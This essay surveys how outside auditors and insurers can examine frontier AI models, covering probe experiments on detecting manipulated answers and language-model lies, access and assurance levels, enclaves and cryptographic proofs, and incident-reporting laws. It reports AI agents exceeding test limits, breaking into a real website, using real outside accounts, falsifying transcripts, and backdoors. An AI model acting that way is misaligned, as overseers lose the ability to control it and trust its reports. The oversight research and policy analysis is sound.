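A neural network calculates its answer in layers. Each hidden layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes them on, and the final step scores each possible answer. An auditor with black-box access sees only the answer. Goyal and colleagues started with black-box access, then revealed the scores, and then the hidden layers one at a time, working back from the output towards the input.

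The researchers replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to audit. It takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict, such as whether a reply is a lie. The researchers knew the right verdicts, so they could train each probe on some cases and score it on others. Probe size represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

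A level curve joins the combinations of access depth and query count that produced equally good audits, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If the curve runs from deep access with few queries to shallow access with many, an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other. If it runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't improve the audit.

### Fairness gaps

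The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of another, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) on artificial data, with gaps of many sizes. A probe estimated the gap using between 4 and 100 queries, and the researchers measured its average error.

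More queries cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone gave an accurate estimate, so more queries could largely replace deeper access.

This is probably because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, and an auditor can estimate averages more accurately by querying the model more. Suppose a model approves about half the applicants in each group. An auditor who compares approval rates for 50 applicants from each group will misjudge the gap by about 8 percentage points on average. With 5,000 from each group, the average error falls to about 0.8 percentage points. This supports NTIA's view that black-box access may be enough to test for discrimination.

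### Manipulated answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's question about one case with the model's response to a different one. For example, the auditor might ask about an applicant the model would reject and receive the response for a similar applicant it would approve. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. To make the substitutes hard to spot, they chose cases with the opposite answer but a similar degree of confidence.

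They measured success by the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Probes given only the answers scored about 0.5, even with 1,400 queries per model and the largest probe. On average, revealing the scores added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

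No number of queries could replace access, because a plain "approve" doesn't show which question produced it. When the probe could see more than the answer, extra queries helped, up to about 100 per model. Even with full access, the average score was only about 0.69, so a probe would often be wrong. The experiment also assumed that the developer sent a genuine response to the wrong question. A developer that invented internal values to fit the right question might be harder to catch.

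### Lies by language models

The third task used four existing language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). A user asked each model whether a statement was true, and the model also received a separate instruction either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

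The table gives average AUROC scores. The figure of 0.73 comes from subtracting the reported gain from extra transcripts.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Extra transcripts narrowed the gap but did not close it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. On this task, a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit of deep access by revealing a single layer.

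The averages combine models with very different results. Using the reply alone, probes scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, so full access had much more room to improve the score on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model on which transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator that based an access requirement on Gemma might therefore ask too little of another model's developer.

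### Why a real audit may go worse

Goyal and colleagues could train their probes because they knew which of the model's replies were lies. A real auditor doesn't know this, and has to train a probe on known lies and hope that the unknown ones look similar. The researchers tested how well this works by trying their probes on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, including a model falsely denying that it knew something to a user who had stated a harmful purpose, and a model describing itself falsely.

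With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. The score for one new kind was about 0.5 on both Llama and Mistral. Extra transcripts often made the probes slightly worse on new lies, and deeper access did the same for some kinds. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. The probes may have partly learned to detect a model that had been ordered to lie, which would be little help with one that lies unprompted.

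The level curves also show the best of the 64 runs at each point, picked by its score on the test cases. A real auditor couldn't do this without the answers.

Another problem is that most of a probe's warnings could be wrong if lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and an auditor runs it on 100,000 replies that include 100 lies. It catches 90 lies but also flags 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its warnings are correct. The probe's AUROC would not reflect this, because AUROC does not depend on how common lies are.

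The experiments may also understate what an auditor could do. The researchers tried only certain probe designs, and a better one might do more with the same access. A human auditor can also follow up a strange reply with a new question, which these probes could not do. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the value of access depends on the task than of how well any real audit would perform.

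Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) doubt that an auditor can trade access for something else. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, they say that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. An auditor with only black-box access would struggle to find one even with the full training data, because the trigger could be any of countless possible inputs. But they also suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation. The two papers are compatible if the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. Sampling will find a fairness gap because it affects many answers, but could miss a backdoor, which may affect almost none.

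### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous AI capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not define "appropriate" in detail.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the results can support |
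|---|---|---|
| 1: Black-box | Queries to several versions, including one without safety training; the model's reasoning; the option to switch off filters; basic information about safeguards and internal tests | A basic assurance that evaluators found no obvious danger |
| 2: Grey-box | Also word probabilities, the filters' responses, further training of the model on the evaluator's own data, and details of the company's test methods | A more reliable estimate of the worst the model can do |
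| 3: White-box | Also the model's full internal workings, the company's complete test reports and transcripts, and details of its training data | The most accurate assessment, including of hidden abilities and of the company's own results |

Further training matters at the second level because a model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to carry out. An evaluator who can train the refusals away can test what a thief or a determined attacker might get from the model.

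At any level of access, an evaluator can do only as much as time allows. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that two outside evaluators had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's later agreement with Goodfire may have changed that.

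### Four levels of assurance about a company

A thorough test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this happens. An auditor may examine the public product while an internal version with wider permissions carries more of the risk. A company may also loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit. Insurers who cover only a "declared and scheduled" model are trying to avoid relying on a test for more than it covered.

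Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence each one justifies in the company as a whole. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a claim it can support | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | Weeks with one system, including queries, the model's reasoning, answer scores and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
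| 2: Moderate | Months, with some access to internal workings, samples of logs, past incidents and interviews across the company | The auditor repeated the company's tests successfully, and the company followed its own release rules | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3: High | Years, with full access to all models, constant monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
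| 4: Very high | Constant checks by independent teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible, but thought the third might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

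The first two levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to expose deliberate deception. They may be enough for an ordinary insurance policy, since an insurer that later discovers deception can often cancel the policy, as Travelers tried to do. They would not be enough for a government checking whether a rival country was keeping to an AI treaty, which is one use Brundage and colleagues have in mind for the fourth level. They would also be poor protection against a catastrophe, because cancelling the policy afterwards does not help the victims.

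The two scales are easy to confuse. Brundage and colleagues include answer scores at their first level, whereas Charnock and colleagues include them only at their second. An evaluator could also have white-box access to one model, the top level on Charnock's scale, but learn too little about the company for the audit to justify more than limited assurance. An underwriter who reads that an evaluator had "level 2 access" should ask what the evaluator saw.

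Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI also doesn't match a single level of assurance exactly, since it is similar in depth to the second level but covers much less of the company.

### What access puts at risk

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out what could go wrong with each kind of access. The three wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, after consulting 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They based the ratings on expert judgement and published research, and call them indicative.

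They consider write access, which lets an evaluator change a model, the riskiest kind. Someone who steals an evaluator's password could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor, and the change would affect everyone who later used that copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues' second level includes some write access because it allows further training, which changes the model. A developer can reduce the danger by giving the evaluator a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

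Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation results as among the least risky things to share overall, but they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high. This matters to insurers, who mostly want results rather than models, because an insurer that has no access to a model can still leak a list of the attacks that work on it.

Even black-box access carries some risk. A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities by sending it a very large number of queries and training another model on the replies.

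The report recommends familiar security measures, such as multi-factor authentication, records of each session and accounts that expire automatically. It makes developers responsible for the technical controls and has them share responsibility with evaluators for most procedures and contract terms. It also suggests that developers check an evaluator's security before granting access. The same check would make sense for an insurer or broker that stores test reports.

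### Security lapses at outside testers

Hurel and colleagues describe an early case of a developer losing control of a model after handing it over. In 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequate controls. Somebody then published the complete model on a file-sharing network, and Meta could not recall the copies.

The tester's own systems can also fail during a test. In August 2026, OpenAI described incidents at two outside testers in which models went beyond the intended limits of a hacking exercise. At one tester, Irregular, a misconfiguration let a model break into a real website that it had apparently mistaken for part of the exercise. The other, the UK's AI Security Institute, had allowed internet access to make the exercise realistic but had not told the agents how they could use it, and some of them used real outside accounts and services. The Institute's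 monitoring detected the activity three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour.

Both incidents show that sharing a model with a tester adds another place where a safeguard can fail, even when the tester specialises in security. Neither incident leaked OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI had agreed to tests with reduced safeguards, which evaluators need to measure what a model can do, and this made the tester's own controls more important. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees the scope of such tests, isolates and monitors them, and decides when to stop them. A developer's insurer has reason to ask about the same things, because an outside tester's mistake could lead to a claim against the developer.

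### Four ways to give access

A developer can limit the danger by controlling where the auditor works and what leaves that place. The table compares four methods.

| Method | Hidden from the auditor | Hidden from the developer | What someone must still trust | Use on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Whatever the developer doesn't provide | Little, since its staff control the room and computers | That the files are complete and the auditor will keep secrets | Yes, including in the Hugging Face review |
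| Monitored remote environment | Usually the model's weights | Little, since the developer can record the queries | That the answers are genuine and the auditor's account is secure | Yes, especially for black-box tests |
| Hardware enclave | The weights | The test questions and the model's replies | The chip, the agreed program, and that customers use the same model | At least one pilot, on a smaller Gemini model |
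| Cryptographic proof | The weights or other private data | Usually nothing, since the developer runs the calculation | The mathematics, the software, and that customers use the same model | Not yet efficient enough for reliable use at scale |

### On-site rooms and remote environments

In an on-site arrangement, the developer first screens the auditors and loads the agreed files onto its own computers. The auditors work there, often with an escort, and the developer checks what they take away. Companies negotiating a merger use similar "clean rooms". They may also use a "clean team", whose members can see a rival's confidential information but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it.

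An auditor working on site can follow up on something unexpected, as METR and Redwood Research did when they realised that OpenAI's first set of transcripts was incomplete. But bringing experts to an office for every question is expensive.

A remote environment saves the auditor from travelling to the developer's site. The auditor logs in with a temporary account, and the developer can offer some grey-box or white-box tools while keeping the weights on its own servers. Government testers have gone beyond simple queries. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British evaluators examined several versions of its safeguards.

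A stricter version lets the auditor ask questions about the data without seeing it. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, describes PySyft, software from the nonprofit of the same name that works this way. The company loads its data onto a server, the researcher sends a question, and the server returns only the answer. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined used PySyft to let outsiders study a language model's unpublished training data. That trial tested the method, but EleutherAI doesn't have the kind of secrets a frontier developer would need to protect.

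Answers can still reveal individual records. Suppose an auditor asks how many of 40 attacks on a safety filter succeeded and learns that 6 did. The auditor then asks about the first 39 attacks and gets the answer 5. The auditor can now tell that the fortieth attack succeeded, although the server never released its result. The company can block overlapping questions or use differential privacy, which adds a little random noise to each answer to hide the effect of any single record. But noise makes small counts less useful, and counts of the most serious incidents are usually small.

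### Hardware enclaves

An evaluator often has secrets too, such as its test questions. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, which is the kind of tailoring that Gallagher Re complained about. An enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner should be unable to read, can protect both sides' secrets.

A test in an enclave works roughly as follows:

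1. The developer and evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may release.
2. The enclave produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running.
3. Both sides check the attestation. The developer then sends its encrypted model and the evaluator sends its encrypted questions.
4. The enclave decrypts them inside the chip, runs the test and releases only the agreed result.

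This would also stop the cheating in Goyal and colleagues' second task. The agreed program sends each question directly to the model, so the developer can't substitute the answer to a different question. But the developer could still load a safer model than the one it sells. Auditors at Brundage and colleagues' second level would check for this by comparing statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models.

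The first trials were small. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute, that ran a set of biology questions on Nvidia chips. Anthropic supplied an open-source model in place of its own, so the pilot tested the procedure without risking Anthropic's secrets.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later trial in which the auditing institute AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or replies. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud service, so the testers relied on them to keep the questions from the company that owned the computers. The claim to be first is OpenMined's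 own. The trial is good evidence that a developer will put a real product in an enclave, but because Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, it is weaker evidence that the method would work for the largest.

Enclaves suit tests that both sides can specify in advance, but they suit investigations much less well. The Hugging Face reviewers learned that agents had falsified some records only after reading far more transcripts, so they could not have written a program at the start to look for this. Charnock and colleagues also complain that everyone involved has to be online at the same time.

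Insurers could still use an enclave to compare models. Several insurers could agree on a secret set of 10,000 routine tasks, and each developer could run its model on them and release only the error rate. No developer would have trained its model for those tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and intends the results to inform voluntary standards, which might make it easier for insurers to agree on a test set.

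### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. To prove a test score, a developer would first publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The developer could not later find different weights that match the code. After running the test, it would produce a proof that the committed model gave the reported answers. The auditor's software could check the proof without access to the weights.

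A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the auditor to trust a chip maker, whereas an enclave does. But the developer normally sees the questions, so it could train a later model on them. Producing the proof also takes much more computing than running the test. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs probably need to become more efficient on large calculations before developers can rely on them at scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) presents both as part of a larger set of tools that includes secure multi-party computation, which is more useful when several companies want to total their losses without showing them to one another.

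A proof can make one answer on an insurance form much more reliable. If a developer says its filter blocked 99% of malicious requests in a test, the insurer could use a proof to confirm the figure without reading any transcripts. But if the developer tested five versions of the filter and proved only the best result, the proof would still be valid, and the insurer would know nothing about the other four. An enclave has the same weakness, because it protects the tests that the developer agrees to run in it but provides no information about any others.

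Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look for undisclosed tests and models by checking how a company used its computing power. If its records show 10,000 hours of work on a group of chips and the disclosed projects account for only 9,000, the auditor can ask what the other 1,000 were used for. They acknowledge that this is technically difficult, and that in lower-level audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's word for the total.

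## Reports and audits required by law

An outside evaluator sees only what its contract with the developer allows. A law can require the developer to disclose more, and by December 2026 California, New York, Illinois and the EU had laws requiring leading AI developers to report serious incidents. Most of these reports go to a government office in confidence. California has also passed two laws that regulate AI auditors, but neither requires a developer to hire one.

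### What California developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some requirements apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

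Much of the law depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

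A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

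The developer must send the report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reporting form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

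Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law exempts both incident reports and these summaries from public records requests. The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The same clause does not mention the summaries, which only staff with a specific need may see.

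The public gets two other documents. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR checked the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report in advance, but nobody does this for the documents required by law, so readers have to trust the company's description of what is missing.

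The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Suppose a developer expects filing a report to cost it $3 million because investigators will ask more questions, and it sees a 25% chance that the state would discover a missing report. The expected fine for not filing is then at most $250,000. A developer that still files the report must have another reason, such as the damage to its reputation if an employee exposes the omission.

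The law protects employees who manage these risks if they warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a serious danger. This protection does not cover warnings to insurers or outside evaluators.

### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the first three categories did not apply. That left the fourth, which applies only if an incident meets all of several conditions.

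One is that the model deceived its developer to get around its controls. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside reviewers later found falsified transcripts, which makes deception much easier to argue, although OpenAI could still deny that the agents had subverted its monitoring.

The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. SB 53 excludes only evaluations meant to produce the deceptive behaviour, and only from the fourth category, although some accounts suggest that it excludes anything that happens during an evaluation. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability inside a sealed environment, and Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that it was meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

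The hardest condition to meet is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking makes a disaster more possible, but so do most improvements in model capabilities, and an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of a billion-dollar loss. A reasonable reply is that the law names autonomous cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control as two of the three routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. The incident lacked only the scale of a catastrophe, and the fourth category exists to catch incidents before they reach that scale. About 700 agents took part in this attack, which is at least some evidence that a larger one has become more likely.

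Snow gave his view 16 days before OpenAI and the outside reviewers published their detailed reports, so he could not have relied on what they said about the falsified records or the number of agents. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but a company's own software rarely attacks a third party in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

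Even if OpenAI had been required to report the incident, the state might not have learned much. If the 15-day deadline ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its agents, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI announced the incident. The report could also have been a few sentences long, far shorter than OpenAI's later technical report. SB 53's form has no questions about what Arnold and Llerena say officials would want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

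The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger SB 53 either. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Outsiders cannot tell whether an absence of reports means that nothing serious enough has happened, that companies interpret the definition narrowly, or that they are breaking the law.

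Outsiders may not learn about enforcement either. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputed this and blamed ambiguous language in its own safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that state officials would not confirm or deny that they were investigating. But the attorney general, Rob Bonta, did announce an investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

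### Where to set the threshold

Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the law makes reporting depend on facts that only an investigation can establish. Ten days after an incident, a developer may not know whether its model was deceptive or just reached its goal in an unexpected way. Arnold and Llerena would require a report when an event is surprising, reveals advanced ability in an area such as biology or hacking, or shows that a safeguard failed. The developer would send a brief notice first and a fuller account after containing the problem. Officials would also have the power to investigate.

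The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file these reports, prefers narrow triggers that exclude trivial cases. It warns that vague triggers lead companies to report inconsistently, and that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts if companies are expected to know the cause already. SB 53's current wording is vague in this way, because two honest companies could easily disagree about what "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

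The burden depends heavily on how much each report must contain. Suppose five developers each record 400 near misses a year. If a state official needs 15 minutes to read a one-page notice of each, reading all 2,000 would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. If each notice were a full investigation that took 20 hours to read and question, the office would need more than 20 full-time staff. Requiring short notices for a wide range of incidents and detailed reports for only a few would therefore avoid most of the flood that the Forum fears. Companies would still worry about who might see the notices.

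Arnold and Llerena also warn that a company may skip or weaken its risk assessments if the law requires a report only when there is an assessment and sets no minimum standard for assessments. SB 53 is partly open to this criticism because it requires developers to send summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk. A large developer must publish and follow an approach to assessing this risk, but it writes the approach itself.

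*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), calls California's SB 53 a critical first step but adds that the state still has to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim, and nobody can now test it. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits.

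OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). By then OpenAI had already faced the embarrassment of disclosing a serious incident. A wider duty to disclose would expose rivals that had kept quiet to similar embarrassment, so supporting it made commercial sense for OpenAI whether or not the company had changed its mind about safety.

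### Reports and confidentiality in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's law does. Under Article 55, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident can involve a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For harm to property or the environment, the Act has no equivalent of California's $1 billion minimum.

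The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report that range from two days for disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. After the first report of any incident, they send updates and a final report, much as Arnold and Llerena recommend for US states.

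A breakout like the one at OpenAI fits the EU's cybersecurity category better than anything in California's SB 53. But the EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack used an internal research model, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover them. SB 53, by contrast, expressly includes models that a company uses only internally.

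Signatories to the Code also commit to having independent outside evaluators test their models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite a proper search. Companies include the results in a report to the AI Office. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

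Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and request access to the model's source code. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

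Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may request only strictly necessary data, and must delete the data when they no longer need it. Officials can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under an adequate confidentiality arrangement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to make use of this. The provision does not extend to insurers.

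### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, according to Arnold and Llerena. An incident that falls outside one state's law will therefore usually fall outside all three, so passing the same definition in more states adds little information about near misses. New York shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred. It has also placed its new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates insurance companies. This might help officials notice when insurers are carrying risks they don't understand, but it doesn't entitle an insurer to see a developer's file.

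Arnold and Llerena also criticise states for restricting what information their officials may share. The federal government would be best placed to act if a developer's internal assessment revealed a danger to national security, but some state laws limit the sharing of these assessments. Developers have good reason to want such limits, because each additional recipient could leak the information. A better rule would let states forward the assessments to named federal agencies that protect them equally well.

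### Laws on auditors

Newsom signed California's two audit laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates independent verification organisations, auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risk. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how auditors apply and what standards they must meet. The agency must consider whether auditors have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and remain free from the assessed company's control. The company may pay them reasonable market rates, but the payment terms can't depend on the result.

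SB 813 does not specify what an auditor may see, so access still depends on a contract with the developer. It also provides that no company has to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's press release *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary and states that it will help ensure AI remains safe, which it can do only for companies that choose to take part.

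Recognised auditors must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and on any changes in their funding or governance that affect their independence. The report doesn't have to include what they found at any developer. An underwriter could use it to judge whether an auditor is credible, but would still have to get the audit findings from the developer.

The other law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. SB 813 defines covered audits as audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules on independence and a way for the public to report misconduct. The auditor must give its report to the company it audited.

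The independence rules could matter for arrangements like Accenture's with Anthropic. A registered auditor may not conduct a covered audit if it has a business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Selling services based on the audited company's main product could easily count as such a relationship. Auditors also may not seek a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards, but the digest of the final law mentions a ban only during the audit.

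The table shows where the information goes under each law.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and model reports | Everyone | The whole document except for redactions |
| SB 53 incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised totals, once a year |
| SB 53 summary of risk from internal use | Office staff who need to know | Exempt from public records requests |
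| EU serious-incident report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential business information stays protected |
| SB 813 auditor's yearly report | The state agency and legislature | Methods and changes in funding, subject to redaction |
| AB 1405 audit report | The audited company | Only information about the auditor, on the state register |

Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects audit requirements to follow and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Goyal and colleagues reported in late November that federal legislation requiring audits of frontier companies was still a proposal.

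In June, Anthropic published a more detailed plan for compulsory evaluation, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes. Developers would regularly have to engage an independent evaluator and give it an unredacted copy of their latest risk report, access to their most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's reasoning, redactions and overall risk assessment. The evaluator could not reveal confidential information, but the developer generally could not otherwise restrict what it published, including complaints about the developer's conduct.

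This would give evaluators much more freedom than OpenAI's contracts allowed in 2025, and more than they would have under the approval rights that Anthropic itself sought over new evaluators four months later. A law like this would resolve that inconsistency, because a company that had publicly promised independence could not privately negotiate it away. Insurers would also benefit, because they could read an expert's judgement of the risk without having to handle the secrets it was based on.

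### Voluntary reviews by the federal government

Under the voluntary White House Accord, OpenAI's agreements with its assessors still determine what the assessors can see and publish. A company that disappoints the government may suffer politically, but the Accord does not legally require it to hand over an incident log.

The Trump administration also has a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, again with the companies' consent. Officials told a small group of firms that they would not publish the framework, according to Semafor. Firms that did not attend the briefing may decline to take part because they know too little about the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

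Secrecy can be justified for parts of such a review, since a published list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass. Keeping the general standard secret is much harder to justify. Suppose two developers each tell an insurer that their model has completed a federal review. One review might have lasted two months and covered the model's safeguards, while the other lasted two days and covered only its knowledge of biology. Without the framework, the insurer could not tell the two reviews apart and would have no sound basis for giving either developer a discount.

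### What an insurer can still obtain

An insurer cannot get a developer's incident reports from California through a public records request. It can read the published frameworks and model reports, and from January 2027 it can look for the yearly incident totals that the state sends to the legislature and the governor. Those totals will not name companies, and state officials must leave out anything that would reveal a trade secret or endanger security. The totals may help an insurer judge the industry as a whole, but they won't help it decide between two applicants.

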